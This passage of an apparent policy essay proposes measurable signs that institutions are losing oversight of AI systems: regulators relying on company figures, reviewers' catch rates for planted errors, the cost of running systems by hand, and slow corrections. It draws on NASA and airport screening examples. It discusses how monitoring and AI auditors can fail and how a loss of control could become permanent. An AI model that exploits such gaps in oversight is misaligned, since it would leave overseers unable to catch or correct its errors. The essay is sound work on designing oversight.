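Suppose the AI sector produces 100 units of computing a year, uses 20 to develop its own next generation and sells 80 to everyone else. Its self-investment share is 20%. Five years later it produces 200 units and uses 120 itself, so the share has risen to 60%, and people outside the sector still get 80 units. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an extreme version in which GDP grows quickly but almost all economic activity supports AI operations.

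A growing industry normally reinvests a high share of its output. If each extra unit of yearly output requires two units of investment, a sector must invest 20% of its output to grow by 10% a year. While that share holds steady, the output left for everyone else also grows by 10% a year. A share that keeps rising while people's use stays flat is more worrying. Even then, the builders may be preparing for future customers, as they may be with current AI spending.

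Before building, a company could state how much computing people outside the sector will use, at what price and by what date, allowing time for construction. An auditor could then compare the promise with the result. Sales from one AI company to another should not count as outside use. The auditor should also count finished tasks, such as medical scans read, because 80 units of computing may do far more for people than they did five years earlier.

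### Regulators who depend on the system for facts

Vaughan attributes the failure of NASA's many overseers to what she calls structural secrecy. Nobody hid the damaged seals, but senior officials relied on the project's own engineers for analysis, so each review repeated the judgement of the one below it. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for funding and could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently. The Presidential Commission was surprised that no witness mentioned the safety staff in many hours of testimony. No one had thought to invite them to the conference call about the launch, held the day before it.

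Governments know even less about what happens inside AI companies. According to Pistillo and colleagues, these companies disclose information voluntarily, sporadically and by their own metrics. A simple measure of how much a regulator depends on companies for information is the share of figures in its decisions that it or another independent body has collected or checked.

It is sensible for regulators to rely on operators for some data, since operators know their equipment best and collecting everything twice would waste money. A regulator can test whether this reliance does any harm by taking its own readings at random and without notice. If 5% of a company's figures are seriously wrong, an inspector who checks 50 of them at random has about a 92% chance of finding at least one serious error.

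Physical readings are especially useful because they don't depend on the operator's software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two missiles that looked identical from outside, though a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. A meter on a power line can similarly check how much electricity a grid delivers, but no instrument can tell whether an AI's ten-year plan is good.

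Regulators could use their own AI to examine such plans, but it might miss the same flaws the planner missed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different AI models often make the same mistakes, and do so more as they become more capable. An AI auditor's approval may therefore be weak evidence that a plan is sound.

### Falling overrides

Suppose a benefits agency's software makes 5,000 decisions a year and staff review all of them. They overturn 500 in the first year and 100 in the third. The agency could announce that its software makes a fifth as many errors, but staff may just be checking its decisions less carefully.

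Planting errors can help tell these explanations apart. In both years, an outside tester secretly adds 100 wrong decisions to those under review. Reviewers catch 60 of them in the first year but only 20 when the test is repeated two years later. If they catch real errors at the same rates, the software made about 833 errors in the first year (500 caught ÷ 0.6) and 500 in the later one (100 caught ÷ 0.2).

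| | First year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions overturned | 500 | 100 |
| Planted errors caught | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Estimated real errors | 833 | 500 |
| Estimated real errors missed | 333 | 400 |

So both explanations are partly right. The software improved, but its errors fell by only 40%, not the 80% one might infer from the overrides. The reviewers also got worse, and more errors probably reached the public than before.

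The calculation assumes that the tester leaves planted cases out of the totals, that the caseload stays similar, that reviewers can't recognise the planted cases, and that every decision they overturned was wrong. If 100 of the first year's 500 overrides were mistakes, the software made about 667 errors that year. The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they were twice as easy to catch in both years, the real totals would be double the estimates, at 1,667 and 1,000, but the fall would still be 40%.

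A hundred planted errors is also a small sample, so the first estimate could reasonably be anywhere from 720 to 1,000 and the later one from 350 to 750. The agency could be confident that errors had fallen by less than 80%, but it would need more planted cases to be sure that reviewers were missing more errors in total.

Many airports already use this method. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage, partly to measure how well screeners perform. A catch rate may also fall through no fault of the screeners. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people find a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. The agency's reviewers may therefore have become worse at spotting errors because the software made fewer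 of them. If so, the estimate of real errors still holds, but blaming the staff would be unfair, and planting more errors might help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports a benefit from that remedy in laboratory tests.

Reviewers may also check less because it is no longer worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on short reports in which each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours. Checking a whole report took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of the reports contained an error. At the benefits agency, about 17% of decisions were wrong at first and 10% later. If lookups and missed errors took the same amount of time there, the reviewers should have kept checking everything. If the error rate had fallen to 2%, checking less would have been reasonable.

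An agency that doesn't want to plant errors can instead re-examine decisions that its reviewers accepted, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. In the later year, reviewers accepted 4,900 decisions, about 400 of them wrong. An independent team that reworked 200 of the accepted decisions from scratch should find about 16 errors. If it found only two, the planted errors were probably harder to spot than real ones.

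The number of overrides means little if people rarely review the AI's work. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record whether a person reviewed a piece of AI work, what defects it had and when someone found them. Such a log would show whether reviewers caught a defect or users found it later.

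### The cost of doing without

A grid company can measure its dependence on AI by having staff run part of the network by hand for a day and recording the cost and the mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regular practice without the AI, along with timed drills in which staff shut it down.

Doing without a system may become more expensive just because the system has become more useful. The company can check by comparing what manual operation costs now with what it cost in the past. Suppose running the network by hand once cost $100 an hour and running it with software cost $80. If the software now costs $60 and manual operation still costs $100, the gap has grown from $20 to $40 only because the software improved. If manual operation now costs $150, the gap is $90, and $50 of that comes from lost ability to run the network by hand. The company would have to allow for a larger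 or more complicated grid, perhaps by comparing itself with a neighbour that kept its operators.

This sign bears most directly on whether a loss of control could become permanent, because Sienicki and Sienicki would call the loss permanent only if people had also lost the means to regain control. An organisation can lose those means unintentionally. To save money, NASA moved more of its safety work to contractors, and many of its own technical experts ended up supervising the contractors from desks.

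### Slow corrections

The last sign is that the institution takes longer to stop a harm after a court, an inspector or an internal test has established it. In April 1984 NASA headquarters ordered a review of the booster seals, due by the end of May. The final answer came in August 1985, almost 15 months late. The Australian government took even longer to respond to criticism of Robodebt.

The delay between proving a harm and fixing it can grow because detection has improved. Suppose a billing error begins in January. Inspectors used to prove such an error in October, and the company fixed it in December. Now inspectors prove it in March, and the company fixes it in September. The delay after proof has grown from two months to six, but customers pay the wrong amount for eight months instead of eleven. Investigators should therefore record when a harm began as well as when someone proved it.

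They can also compare how quickly the institution corrects mistakes that cost it money and mistakes that cost the public money. If a company corrects undercharging within a week but takes a year to correct overcharging by the same software, technical difficulty is a poor excuse. Some delays are more understandable because the evidence is unclear. Vaughan notes that NASA always stopped flying to fix a problem that could clearly destroy the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but was slow to act on the seals because the evidence looked ambiguous.

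### A trial at the power company

These signs could show that the power company kept expanding and that its regulator relied on its forecasts. They would not settle whether its customers needed the extra electricity, but a trial without discounts would.

Suppose the company serves 100 similar districts. It picks 50 at random and charges customers there the full cost of their electricity, including the cost of new plants. The other 50 keep the discounts. To avoid making anyone poorer, the company gives each household in the full-price districts a rebate equal to the average discount, regardless of how much electricity the household uses.

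After ten rounds, demand has grown from 100 to 163 units. If it settles at about 150 in the full-price districts, most of the growth met a need people would pay for. If it falls to 110, 53 of the 63 extra units depended on the discounts. Because the company chose the districts at random, a recession or a cold winter should affect both groups about equally. The trial is also fair to growth like Insull's, because if larger plants made electricity cheaper, the full cost would be lower too and customers would keep the saving.

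Waiting until the tenth round would bias the result in the company's favour, because customers who had removed their gas boilers would have to keep buying electricity. The company could partly correct for this by looking separately at new homes whose owners had not yet chosen a heating system.

An earlier trial would be even better. The discounts raise demand by only 5% in the first round, but a trial could detect this increase. If demand varies between districts by about 5% for unrelated reasons, comparing 50 districts with 50 others gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. A regulator could require such a trial before approving a new plant, but would still have to assess harm to people downwind separately.

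### Which signs come early enough

Slow corrections are a late warning, because people have already been hurt by then. A regulator's dependence, a falling catch rate and lost manual skills can all show up before a problem occurs, since they concern people's ability to notice and fix one.

| Sign | When it would appear | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators depend on the system's figures | Before any harm | Public auditors |
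| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors | Before most of the harm, if testing is regular | Outside testers with a legal right of access |
| Running by hand costs more than it used to | Before an emergency, if drills are regular | Grid reliability bodies and safety inspectors |
| Goals change to suit the measurements | Often early, but managers can dispute it | Public auditors, researchers and journalists |
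| Self-investment rises while people's use stays flat | Years later, once construction has finished | National statistics offices |
| Corrections take longer | After people have been hurt | Courts and ombudsmen |

Pistillo and colleagues want an American standards body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to create a common reporting standard for AI companies, which would then report directly to the government. That would help oversee AI developers, but a water utility that runs on their software would still need its own inspector.

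Whoever collects the figures should not depend on the institution for money. After the Challenger accident, the commission called for an independent safety office with its own funding and authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office without that authority, and the safety staff at its centres were still funded by the programmes they were supposed to check. The investigators of the Columbia accident found this arrangement still in place 17 years later. Testers must also keep their plans secret, because reviewers who know when planted errors will arrive can be careful only that week.

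Nearly all of these tests need an early measurement for comparison. A grid company can measure how well its staff run the network by hand while they still do so regularly. If it holds its first drill ten years after they stop, it will see how badly they perform but won't be able to tell how much skill they have lost.
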